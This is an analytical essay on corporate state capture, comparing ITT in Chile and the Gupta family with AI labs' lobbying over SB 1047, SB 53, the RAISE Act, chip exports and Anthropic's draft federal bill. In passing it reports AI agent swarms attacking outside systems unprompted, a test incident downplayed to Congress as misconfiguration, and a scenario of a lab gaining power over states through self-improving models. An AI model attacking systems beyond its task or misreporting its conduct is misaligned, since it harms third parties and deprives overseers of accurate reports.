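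John McCone, an ITT director, had once run the CIA and still advised it. In July 1970 he telephoned the agency's director, Richard Helms. Soon afterward, ITT's chairman, Harold Geneen, met the CIA's head of operations for Latin America. ITT offered the agency $1 million to support Jorge Alessandri, Allende's conservative opponent. The CIA refused the money but advised ITT on how to get its own funds to Alessandri safely. U.S. Senate investigators later found that at least $350,000 from ITT had reached the campaign, along with about the same amount from other American companies.

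Outsiders had another chance to stop Allende after the September election. He came first with only 36% of the vote, so the constitution required the Chilean Congress to choose between him and Alessandri. Newspaper reports in *US and ITT in Chile* (1973), a file of clippings that the CIA kept, describe an offer at this stage of $1 million for any American government plan that would stop Allende, though the Senate investigators date the offer to before the election. The CIA then approached ITT, and a CIA official proposed wrecking the Chilean economy, for example by getting banks to delay loans and companies to withdraw technical help. ITT thought this unworkable and declined.

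Meanwhile President Nixon had ordered the CIA to keep Allende from taking office, and the agency contacted officers who were plotting a coup. Nixon kept the effort secret even from the State and Defense Departments. One group of plotters fatally shot the army's commander, René Schneider, in a failed kidnapping. Allende took office anyway. According to the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), the CIA then spent $8 million in Chile over three years, mostly to sustain the opposition. The committee found no evidence of direct US involvement in the coup that overthrew Allende in September 1973.

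The American government had its own reasons for opposing Allende. The National Security Archive (2020) published White House records, some of which the Ford administration had withheld from the Senate. In them, Henry Kissinger warned Nixon that a successful elected Marxist government would set an example for other countries, especially Italy. Nixon would probably have tried to stop Allende even without ITT's involvement. The CIA's account also separates the government's actions from ITT's, though the agency had an interest in doing so. Warren (1978), in *Chile*, an internal CIA memorandum, insists that ITT made the first approach and that the agency never handled ITT's money, but admits that the CIA "actively pursued an advisory role" before the election.

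ITT didn't get what it wanted. Chile's government took control of the telephone company in 1971, and talks over compensation collapsed the next year after the columnist Jack Anderson published ITT's internal papers. Geneen told a shareholder, "I think we did right," but a Senate subcommittee concluded in 1973 that the company had "overstepped" the line of acceptable corporate behaviour, though it had apparently broken no law.

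Prosecutors had difficulty punishing anyone for misleading the Senate. The Justice Department charged two ITT men with perjury, and The Washington Post's *ITT Executive Enters Innocent Plea to Perjury* (1978) reported that one of them, Edward Gerrity, pleaded not guilty. The government later dropped the case because a trial might have exposed national secrets, according to *R. Berrellez; ITT Inquiry Figure*, the Los Angeles Times' obituary of the other defendant. *ITT Jury Dismissed, Deadline Set* recounts that Helms had been allowed to plead no contest to a misdemeanour after threatening to reveal secrets in court. Working with an intelligence service may by itself make a company hard to prosecute, which could matter for AI labs that do classified work.

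### The Guptas in South Africa

The Gupta brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh, came to South Africa from India in the 1990s and built businesses in computers, mining and media. They wanted contracts from the government and the large companies it owned. To get them, they relied mainly on their friendship with Jacob Zuma, who became president in 2009 and whose son was their business partner.

Judge Raymond Zondo's commission of inquiry, which sat from 2018 to 2022, found that Zuma removed Themba Maseko, the government's head of communications, for refusing to steer state advertising to the family's newspaper. It also accepted the testimony of Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, that one of the brothers had offered him 600 million rand to become finance minister and work with the family. Jonas refused. Weeks later, in December 2015, Zuma fired the finance minister and appointed Des van Rooyen,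 a little-known MP who had been visiting the Guptas' home. The currency fell so sharply that Zuma replaced van Rooyen after four days.

Other appointments lasted longer. Mosebenzi Zwane became minister of mineral resources in September 2015 and soon travelled to Switzerland, where the Guptas were negotiating to buy a coal mine. Eskom, the state electricity company, then paid a Gupta company about 660 million rand in advance for coal, which helped the company buy the mine. Transnet, the state rail company, ordered 1,064 locomotives for over 50 billion rand, and Chinese manufacturers passed about a fifth of their earnings from the order to companies linked to the Guptas' associate Salim Essa. The commission estimated that tainted state contracts totalled about 57 billion rand, nearly all from Eskom and Transnet.

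South Africa had a free press and independent courts, but the president could appoint any minister he liked, and ministers picked the boards of state companies. The ruling party, which had a large majority, shielded Zuma in parliament for years, and the police and prosecutors did little.

The arrangement collapsed because the Gupta family never controlled everyone. Thuli Madonsela, the official ombudsman, investigated it in 2016 and called for the inquiry that Zondo later led. Banks closed the family's accounts. In 2017 journalists published a huge leak of emails from the family's businesses, and in February 2018 Zuma's own party forced him to resign. By the end of 2020 Zondo's commission had interviewed 278 witnesses. It had no power to convict anyone, and the brothers deny wrongdoing, but this is the best-documented modern case of state capture in the narrow sense.

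### What the cases share

The East India Company installed nawabs and collected taxes, and the Guptas helped choose ministers and made their money from state companies. ITT had no such influence over appointments or public money, and it failed. Three cases can't prove a rule, but they fit the idea that even a rich, well-connected company can't control a government unless it also controls appointments or revenue.

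Only the East India Company had an army. ITT and the Guptas each depended on an ally with public power. The CIA pursued the White House's aims rather than ITT's, and the Guptas lost most of their power when Zuma was forced from the presidency.

Secrecy was less common. The East India Company hid its bribes in London but ruled Bengal openly, since nobody there could stop it. ITT and the Guptas had to hide their actions because voters, courts or legislators could still have stopped them.

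These cases were chosen because of how they turned out, so they can't show how likely a given company is to take over a government. They also can't show how much more common a trait is among companies that seek such control than among those that don't. ITT had a former spy chief on its board, for example, but quite a few companies that don't seek to control any government probably have one too. The sample also leaves out any company that hid its control well enough never to be caught.

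### Are AI labs the new chartered companies?

Several writers think AI labs are like the companies that controlled governments, or could become like them. Mukunda compares the labs directly with the East India Company. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the G7 summit in 2026, where leaders treated them as peers, and Mukunda worries that one day the companies will invite the leaders instead. *The Invisible Charter* argues that labs are following the East India Company's path from trade to government, because they supply AI to countries that can't inspect it, copy it or do without it. On this view, a country that depends on a lab's technology gradually lets the lab set the country's norms. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the rocket company SpaceX, which it describes as gaining market power and exploiting gaps in the law.

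Dalrymple's comparison covers big technology companies in general, and some of it is weak. He compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's GDP, but market value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while GDP measures one year's output. His best military example is Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's army came to rely on after 2022, rather than any AI model. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* quotes another of his examples, in which the US Army made OpenAI's chief product officer a lieutenant colonel in a new reserve unit in June 2025, along with executives from Meta and Palantir. Dalrymple thinks this puts them ahead of their 18th-century counterparts, but a lieutenant colonel takes orders from many higher-ranking officers.

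*Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that technology companies aren't sovereign because they control no territory and depend on states for legal and practical support. The labs also have no charter like the Company's, and they can't tax anyone, run courts or declare war. American judges and police can easily reach their main offices, whereas orders from London took months to reach Calcutta.

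Nobody has produced evidence that a frontier lab can choose or dismiss ministers. Elon Musk came closer than any other head of a frontier lab to holding state power himself. He spent heavily to help elect Trump and then ran a government cost-cutting office for a few months in 2025. Dalrymple also cites David Sacks's time as AI czar, but Sacks was not there on Anthropic's behalf. Governments are a source of revenue for the labs, so the labs have a reason to please them, and governments can withhold payment.

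The comparison works better for countries with no frontier lab of their own. Bengal couldn't summon the Company's directors or rewrite its charter, and a small country that runs its tax office on an American model would have a similar problem. Unlike Bengal, though, that country could switch to another supplier or download an open-weight model.

The labs might later acquire what they lack today. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a vast advantage, until the police and army had to rely on one company's models for protection. If those models obeyed the company, it would no longer need soldiers or officials of its own. A reader who posts as Linch replied that the government would more likely nationalise the labs, partly or fully. Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company's possessions,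 which Dalrymple takes as proof that "states can master corporations". But the Company's army grew over decades and on another continent, so Parliament had time to try one law after another, whereas a government in Cotra's scenario might have only months.

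## Writing the rules: laws, standards and agreements between labs

The large frontier labs all try to shape the laws they will have to obey. Anthropic has backed some AI safety bills, pressed for changes to others and, in 2026, drafted one of its own. David Sacks and other conservatives think the company wants expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford, while many safety advocates and critics on the left think it wants rules too weak to constrain it.

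### How a safety rule can favour a large lab

Suppose a law makes every AI developer write risk assessments, hire auditors and report incidents, at a cost of $5 million a year regardless of size. A giant lab with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of it on compliance, and would probably have to sell itself or stop training models. The giant would then have one fewer competitor, even if nobody there had supported the law for that reason.

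California's SB 53, an AI transparency law passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A threshold like that changes the result:

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |
| $600 million | 0.8% of revenue | 0.8% of revenue |
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |

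The mid-sized company still pays a share of its revenue about 83 times as large as the giant's, but a cost of 0.8% wouldn't drive many companies out of business. A company that crossed the threshold by growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would take in $2 million more but pay $5 million more.

A rule can favour one company over another even apart from compliance costs. If a regulator has to approve each model before release, the wait hurts a company with nothing else to sell more than one with older models already on the market. A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models hits open-weight developers hardest, as they have long complained, and even Meta's wealth wouldn't help it comply.

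It also matters who pays the inspectors. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile account of the AI safety campaign, uses the American meat inspection law of 1906 as a precedent. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, which had reopened European markets to them, but they fought successfully to keep the Treasury paying for it. Smaller packers then had to meet the same requirements. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the labs could pay their own evaluators. That would save taxpayers money, but it would also give evaluators a reason to please the labs.

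### Sacks's charge and Erickson's version

The argument dates from 2023. That May, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared AI executives who would profit from regulatory barriers to Yandle's bootleggers. In July, Dario Amodei told senators that Anthropic aimed to lead by example, and he recommended testing and auditing powerful new models (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023).

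On the All-In podcast in May 2025, Sacks accepted that job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence were legitimate worries, but said Anthropic was exaggerating them to get headlines. He thought there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about", according to Freedom Bunker, but did not say what it was.

On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups.

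Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei's *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) praised recent remarks by Vice President JD Vance and listed the company's work with federal agencies, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. None of this really answers Sacks, since a company can get on well with a government and still want rules that hurt its competitors. Anthropic's better reply is that the bills it supported exempt smaller developers.

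By August 2026 Sacks had left his post as AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He was now opposing a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks attributed the idea to Amodei and Demis Hassabis. He said the regulator would really be a government agency that tests and approves models before release, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". Fortune (2026) answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

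Sacks might be right about the queue, because drug approvals do take years. But a slow regulator would also delay Anthropic, which releases new models every few months. To show that the delay amounts to capture, he would need a reason to think that Anthropic's models would be approved faster than other companies' or that waiting would hurt Anthropic less. The government had also begun holding models back without any such law. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called this the clearest sign so far of a licensing regime.

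Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, made a fuller case in Townhall in September. He argued that audits are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic a lot of money. Amodei had called for audits and, by Erickson's account, hadn't mentioned liability. Erickson also thought that a federal approval process would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from Meta's open models, which he estimated were about four months behind the best closed models.

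Erickson's point about liability is good, because a company trying to keep out competitors probably would prefer audits to lawsuits. The rest of his case has gaps. He writes that under a process keyed to model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not", but a start-up below a size threshold usually escapes the rules altogether. Meta, the competitor he considers most exposed, made over $60 billion in profit the year before, so the cost of audits can't be the threat to it. The column ends by disclosing that Claude wrote nearly all of it, after Erickson asked it to connect his points. Claude's authorship adds no evidence about Anthropic, because Claude was working from the material it was given.

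### State laws

#### SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. Among other changes, it asked them to drop a planned state agency and to let the state sue mainly when a disaster had happened or was imminent, rather than whenever a company's precautions looked poor.

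Legislators made several of these changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says Anthropic publicly opposed the bill, which is a fair description of its position in July but not in August.

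OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even after the amendments, arguing that the federal government should set safety rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic was friendlier to the bill than most of its rivals, but used its influence to loosen the requirements that would have applied to Anthropic itself. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model, so this doesn't look like an attempt to burden them with paperwork. Amodei later told KQED that the required tests were too rigid and would quickly have become outdated. That may well be true, but a company that didn't want the tests would also say it.

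#### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less of developers. Under it, large developers must publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, calling it a solid path towards thoughtful AI governance, and Newsom signed it later that month. Amodei told KQED that it could have gone further, but that he liked its distinction between large and small companies because Anthropic didn't want to hold back competitors or be suspected of doing so.

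This weakens the accusation Sacks made two weeks after the signing. If Anthropic had wanted to crush small rivals, it would have had reason to oppose the $500 million threshold, or at least to keep quiet about it. But the endorsement isn't strong evidence of self-sacrifice. Anthropic already published safety policies and risk reports, so the law mostly obliged it to continue, while putting some pressure on competitors that published less. Amodei has said the company argued for a stronger version at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and Sacks's later attack supports his claim about the danger.

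OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed up to federal or European ones. That month it also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had campaigned for the bill. Calvin said the company demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it was looking into who funded Encode, which had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. After the signing, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was "pleased" with the law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*.

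A year later, OpenAI sounded more like Anthropic. On 9 September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four bills then pending in California. Google had asked in June for audits of frontier models under government oversight. The large labs' agreement alone doesn't show whether they all see regulation as a barrier to competitors or are responding to the same accidents and the same voters.

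#### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required safety plans from the biggest developers and set fines in the millions of dollars. Anthropic took no official position at the time, but Clark complained publicly that the bill was too broad and that its fines might endanger smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, answered that he had written the bill so that it wouldn't apply to those companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it.

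The Center for AI Safety counts this as lobbying to weaken the bill. Clark's remarks support that reading, but they don't show whether Anthropic had much influence on the final changes, since Hochul was hearing from the whole industry. Clark said he objected on behalf of small companies, which is the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts. That concern may have been a convenient excuse, since the bill mostly didn't affect small companies.

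### Chip export controls

Anthropic has asked the US government for years to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) describes recommendations the company sent to the White House in March 2025, including tighter controls and government agreements covering the largest foreign buyers. Microsoft and Nvidia were lobbying against tighter controls. That September, Amodei and Clark again pressed lawmakers and officials for export controls, and also for national transparency rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025).

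Wilcox sees this as protectionism. Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, which compete with Claude on price. With fewer chips, these developers would probably make worse models, which would help Anthropic. The policy therefore resembles one of Stigler's examples, in which an industry asks the state to act against substitutes for its product.

Amodei replies that the controls let democracies bargain over AI safety from a position of strength. He also says that the policy has caused trouble with partners "on whom we are very dependent". Nvidia makes many of the chips that Anthropic trains on, so antagonizing it is a real disadvantage. Anthropic also loses revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those that operate through third countries. It may still have favored the controls partly because they would weaken Chinese competitors.

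Whatever its motive, Anthropic has lost at least one important dispute over chip exports. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China. That decision would be hard to explain if Anthropic had captured American export policy.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the cartel objection

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

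1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, with some way of verifying it.

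The second step drew the accusation of a cartel. Amodei admitted that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Erickson also quotes him as writing that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated the discussions or at least made them possible. Sacks answered, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

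The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could easily be one. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. Labs that privately agreed to limit their pace would therefore be taking a serious legal risk, and a careful lawyer would advise them to ask for the government's involvement. Each lab is still free to slow down by itself, as Sacks's complaint implies.

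A cartel can still do harm when the government is involved. In 1933 Congress suspended much of antitrust law and let industries write their own codes of fair competition under federal supervision. Many used the codes to keep prices up or output down, until the Supreme Court struck down the system two years later.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A uniform speed limit tends to keep the leader ahead. But the leader would also have to give up letting AI improve itself without restraint, from which it would gain the most. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, which would be strange if the plan helped only Anthropic, but less strange if it helped all the leading labs against everyone else.

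Whether a pacing agreement worked as a cartel would depend on details that Amodei's outline mostly leaves open. If a public body set the limits, applied them to whichever models were most dangerous and let newcomers catch up, the agreement would look like safety regulation. If the labs set the limits in private and also applied them to companies well behind the frontier, Sacks's word "cartel" would fit. The evaluators' independence would also matter, and Sacks disputes that of METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as an example.

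Amodei proposed voluntary standards alongside legislation because laws take time. "AI companies can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would be quicker, but it would leave the companies to decide what is safe enough, at least until a government stepped in. Sacks also wants the companies to take responsibility for safety. He said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that making products safe was "on them", and that developers who couldn't do it should step aside. He and Amodei disagree about whether competing companies can each do this on their own.

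### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a bill on Capitol Hill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
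- The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.
- Independent evaluators, registered with Commerce, would examine the labs periodically. A lab could pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce.
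- Federal law would override some state laws, including parts of California's.

Calvin objected most to combining the last provision with the first two. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints Calvin's reading of the bill. In that reading, states could not suspend a model to protect their citizens, and only the federal government could. But before a judge could grant the order, the agency's head would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that a court might find it harder to stop a dangerous model under Anthropic's bill than under existing law.

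Zvi thought the bill might be worse than nothing. It resembled the FRONTIER Act, a compromise already before the House of Representatives, but with stronger preemption and weaker enforcement. He inferred that Anthropic feared a government that might enforce rules against it more than one that couldn't enforce rules against anyone. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, cited Anthropic's own June 2026 framework against the company. It said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Bores thought the draft bill fell short of this standard and was in places weaker than some state laws.

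The technology journalist Brian Merchant went further in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026). He called the bill a bad joke and a form of regulatory capture, since it would require very little of Anthropic and weaken the demand for tougher rules. He noted that none of the past summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, had come near the threshold. He also wrote that the bill would explicitly permit models to risk killing dozens of people "without penalty". Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) likewise concluded that the government couldn't regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Both overstate what the bill would permit, because the threshold governs when a judge may halt a model, and according to Anthropic the bill would leave companies liable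 for smaller harms.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors a continuing role and better access to information, but gave the government far less power to write detailed rules or order an emergency shutdown. He could see an honest reason for this, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had cause to worry about that, since the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But Bullock was surprised that the auditors wouldn't need a government licence, because unlicensed auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

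#### Cimino's answer

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned ideas from the June framework into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said that preemption should be narrow, and he promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking but accepted that the bar mustn't be "so high that the power never gets used". He added that the government would keep its other national security powers and export controls. If so, the draft might not have prevented the June suspension, which the government imposed through an export control directive.

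Cimino defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion by pointing out that it came from California law. The numbers do match, but SB 53, the California law, uses them to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may step in. A threshold that is sensible for the first purpose can be far too high for the second.

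Zvi gave Cimino credit for the draft's provision letting a court halt a lab's internal use of a model. Earlier bills had no such provision, and Zvi called it a big improvement, but he was otherwise unconvinced. Cimino had compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Zvi answered that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas losing control of a frontier model might be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

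Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) proposed much tougher rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, not just before releasing it. According to the summary in Hot Air, government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing, and the government could block training as well as release through an administrative process. Amodei also wanted a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These principles would meet several of the objections to the October draft. Sacks asked whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for", and safety advocates were asking a similar question.

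### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

After criticizing the bill, Calvin listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Zvi reproduces the list along with Amodei's reply. Four of the items are about racing ahead: the computing deals, the spending on automated AI research, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

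Two are about the company's voluntary promises. It had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop, and had created a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on the internal use of models.

Calvin's remaining three objections bear directly on governments. The first was to the draft bill. The second was to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's attacks on outside systems during tests were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim the company later walked back. The third was to Anthropic's remark, after a White House agreement with the labs on AI safety, that "you can't do safety from second place".

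Amodei thanked Calvin and said companies of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism almost every day. He considered the first four items ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the last three could have been handled better.

Amodei then gave his own list of steps from the past year that had lost Anthropic money or political favour. Besides the state laws and the China policies, it included safeguards against biological weapons so strict that they block legitimate scientists and lose customers to competitors. Anthropic had also delayed the general release of its Mythos models from February to June, until its protections against hacking were stronger, and Amodei thinks the delay used up much of a lead of several months. He argued that these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's complaints.

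Both lists may help show whether Anthropic cares about safety at all, but most of their entries don't bear on the narrower question of how it treats regulation. One entry on each list does, and the two conflict. Amodei cited his June essay, in which he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the essay at the time, and Amodei says the company was attacked intensely for it. Calvin cited the draft bill that would have made this power very hard to use. The essay lost Anthropic some goodwill in Washington, but the bill deserves more weight because it would have determined what the government could do.

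### Too much regulation or too little

Sacks, Erickson and Wilcox accuse Anthropic of seeking too much regulation, while Calvin, Zvi and Merchant accuse it of offering too little. Both could be right if the company wanted rules that were hard on other developers and easy on itself. So far the record better supports the claim that it wanted easy rules for itself. On SB 1047 and in the draft bill, Anthropic tried to limit the state's power to act against large labs before a disaster. There is less evidence that it sought domestic rules that would fall mainly on small companies, and it has praised the threshold that protects them. Chip controls burden competitors, but mostly Chinese ones.

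For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about what regulatory capture might look like in the United States. The specialists mainly feared that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. As ways for companies to influence policy, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and 10 influence over academics. Seven thought that officials might defer to the industry because of its prestige.

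These are a small group's impressions of the whole industry, not measurements of what companies did. But "setting the agenda" describes the October draft fairly well. Anthropic wrote it before most members of Congress had decided what they wanted, and Zvi's main worry was that members would use it as a starting point.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives some evidence against the theory that it supports regulation to shut out rivals. In passages that Lansing quotes, the company warned investors that the rules it advocates could raise its own costs or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies tend to list even unlikely risks in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence. Still, a company that expected regulation to help it in this way would have to be careful about telling shareholders the opposite.

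### Applying the capture standard

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone alleging regulatory capture should define the public interest in a way others could dispute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused it.

Both groups of critics can meet the first requirement. For Sacks, the public interest is fast innovation and open competition, which one could check by counting the start-ups that a law drives out. For Calvin, it is protection from catastrophe. Anthropic's June framework is also a useful standard, because anyone can compare it with the draft bill clause by clause.

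The charge of capture mostly fails on the second requirement. By late 2026 Congress had passed no AI safety law, Anthropic's draft was only a proposal, and the chip controls had changed in ways the company opposed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker than their sponsors first wanted, but they gave large labs new duties. Even if industry pressure trimmed them, they would be weakly captured at most. SB 1047 is the clearest case of a bill changing as Anthropic asked, but Newsom vetoed it.

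On the third requirement, it is well documented that Anthropic wrote letters, requested amendments and drafted a bill. Its influence on SB 1047 is also plausible, since legislators adopted several of its requests soon after it made them. Nobody has produced evidence that it meant to gain at the public's expense. The draft bill is the closest thing to such evidence, because it did not meet the company's own stated condition for overriding state law and it weakened the provisions that could stop Anthropic's models. But a company that distrusted how this administration would use a shutdown power would have written much the same text.

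The evidence therefore shows influence, and it gives some support to the claim that Anthropic attempted corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules, but little to Sacks's version. Amodei's November principles provide another test of the company when a new Congress meets in January 2027. If its lobbyists ask for licensed auditors and a shutdown power the government can use quickly, the October draft will look more like a clumsy compromise. If they keep circulating something like that draft, Calvin's reading will be much harder to dismiss.

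## Money: elections and lobbying

Anthropic spends about $2 million a quarter on lobbying the federal government, and it has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Other AI companies, their leaders and their investors also put large sums into American politics before the November 2026 midterm elections. Critics accused each donor of trying to buy politicians.

### What donors and lobbyists have to disclose

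A company that lobbies the federal government must report every quarter how much it spent, which bills and topics its lobbyists raised, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. It doesn't have to name the officials or say what it asked them for. The topics in Anthropic's report for July to September 2026 include the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act and the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Such a list doesn't show whether the company wanted a bill passed, weakened or dropped. The public learned what was in Anthropic's draft federal bill only because someone leaked it.

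The totals are only roughly comparable because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending for that quarter at $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to how the spending was counted. Separate state rules cover lobbying of state governments.

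Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and they may not coordinate with the candidates they support. But they can take money from 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which can keep their own donors secret. Such a nonprofit can also spend on elections itself, as long as politics isn't its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that politics must account for less than half of its spending.

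Both of the main AI political networks combine super PACs with a nonprofit. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports a single, light federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Its affiliates are Think Big, for Democrats, and American Mission, for Republicans. Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former congressmen founded to oppose Leading the Future, campaigns for AI safeguards. Its affiliates are the super PAC Public First, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans.

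### Anthropic's $40 million

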